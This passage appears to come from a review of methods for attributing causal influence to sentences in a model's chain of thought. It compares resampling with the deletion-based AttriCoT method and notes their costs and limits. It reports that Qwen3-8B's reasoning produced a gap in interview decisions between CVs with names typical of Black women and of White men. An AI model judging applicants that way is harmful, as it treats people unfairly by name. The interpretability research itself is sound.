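Such effects can be small. In a further experiment, Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview applicants for an IT job, using the same CVs under names that suggested different genders and ethnicities. They generated 500 reasoning texts for each version, resampled only once from each sentence, and averaged over groups of similar sentences. For one CV, the sentence with the most negative effect, "So maybe he's too senior", lowered the chance of an interview by 2.7 percentage points. Yet differences in which sentences appeared accounted, on average, for 77.5% of the gap between applicants with names typical of Black women and of White men. That figure comes from a regression, and the link was statistically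 significant for only five of the eight CVs.

The same data show that correlations between sentences and outcomes are misleading on their own. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined the outcome.

### Attribution within the text as written

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, object that resampling takes a great deal of computation and that it explains a distribution of texts instead of the one the user saw. They are right about the computation. The reasoning texts in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so 100 continuations per sentence would require generating roughly 30 million tokens for one text.

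Their alternative, AttriCoT, generates nothing. It deletes one sentence at a time from the existing text and runs the model over what remains, to see how much less probable each later sentence has become. It then fits a linear model,

```
log P(sentence t) ≈ base value + Σ (weight of earlier sentence s on t) × (1 if s is present, 0 if deleted)
```

in which the weights are the influence scores. Sentences of the prompt receive weights in the same way. For a text of 144 sentences this takes about 150 passes, or some 600,000 tokens that the model reads but does not have to write.

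Wei and colleagues tested the scores by deleting the sentences with the highest influence on a given later sentence and measuring how far the later sentence's log probability fell. On a set of school maths problems, AttriCoT scored 3 to 19% higher than the better version of a method from *Thought Anchors* that blocks the model's attention to a sentence. This test favours AttriCoT because it measures the same quantity that AttriCoT estimates. Wei and colleagues did not compare AttriCoT with resampling.

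The advantage of keeping the later text fixed is that it stops a backup from operating. If we delete "The purpose is harmless" from the reasoning and change nothing else, the model cannot write it again, so we can see the sentence's direct effect on the words that followed. This is close to what Beckers does when he removes an arrow.

Scoring a fixed text cannot show whether the reply would have been a refusal, because a refusal would have been a different text. Suppose that one sentence of the reasoning introduces an abbreviation. Deleting it makes every later use of the abbreviation less probable, so AttriCoT will give the sentence a high score, even if the model was equally likely to refuse with or without it. The score is relevant to why the model wrote these exact words, but explaining a missing refusal requires resampling the continuations and counting the refusals among them.

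Defenders of resampling can also answer, as they can to the investigator's objection, that V after each prefix is a fact about this run. Resampling leaves out only the text after the sentence, and it has to, because that text is what might have been different.

Like handwritten edits, deletion may produce a text that the model would hardly ever write. And if either of two sentences is enough to produce a third, deleting one at a time will make both look unimportant. Wei and colleagues tried deleting some sentences in pairs, which improved the scores slightly, but a linear model cannot represent "either one is enough". They list both the linear equations and the one-at-a-time deletions as limitations.

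The computation needed for resampling is easier to reduce than its critics suggest. The study of CVs pooled similar sentences so that one continuation from each was enough, and an investigator with a single run can limit resampling to selected places. Macar and colleagues expect such reductions, though for now they consider the method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it runs. AttriCoT's scores could help choose those places, but probably not reliably. Bogdan and colleagues compared resampling with their own attention-blocking method, which, like AttriCoT, keeps the text fixed. The average correlation was only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.
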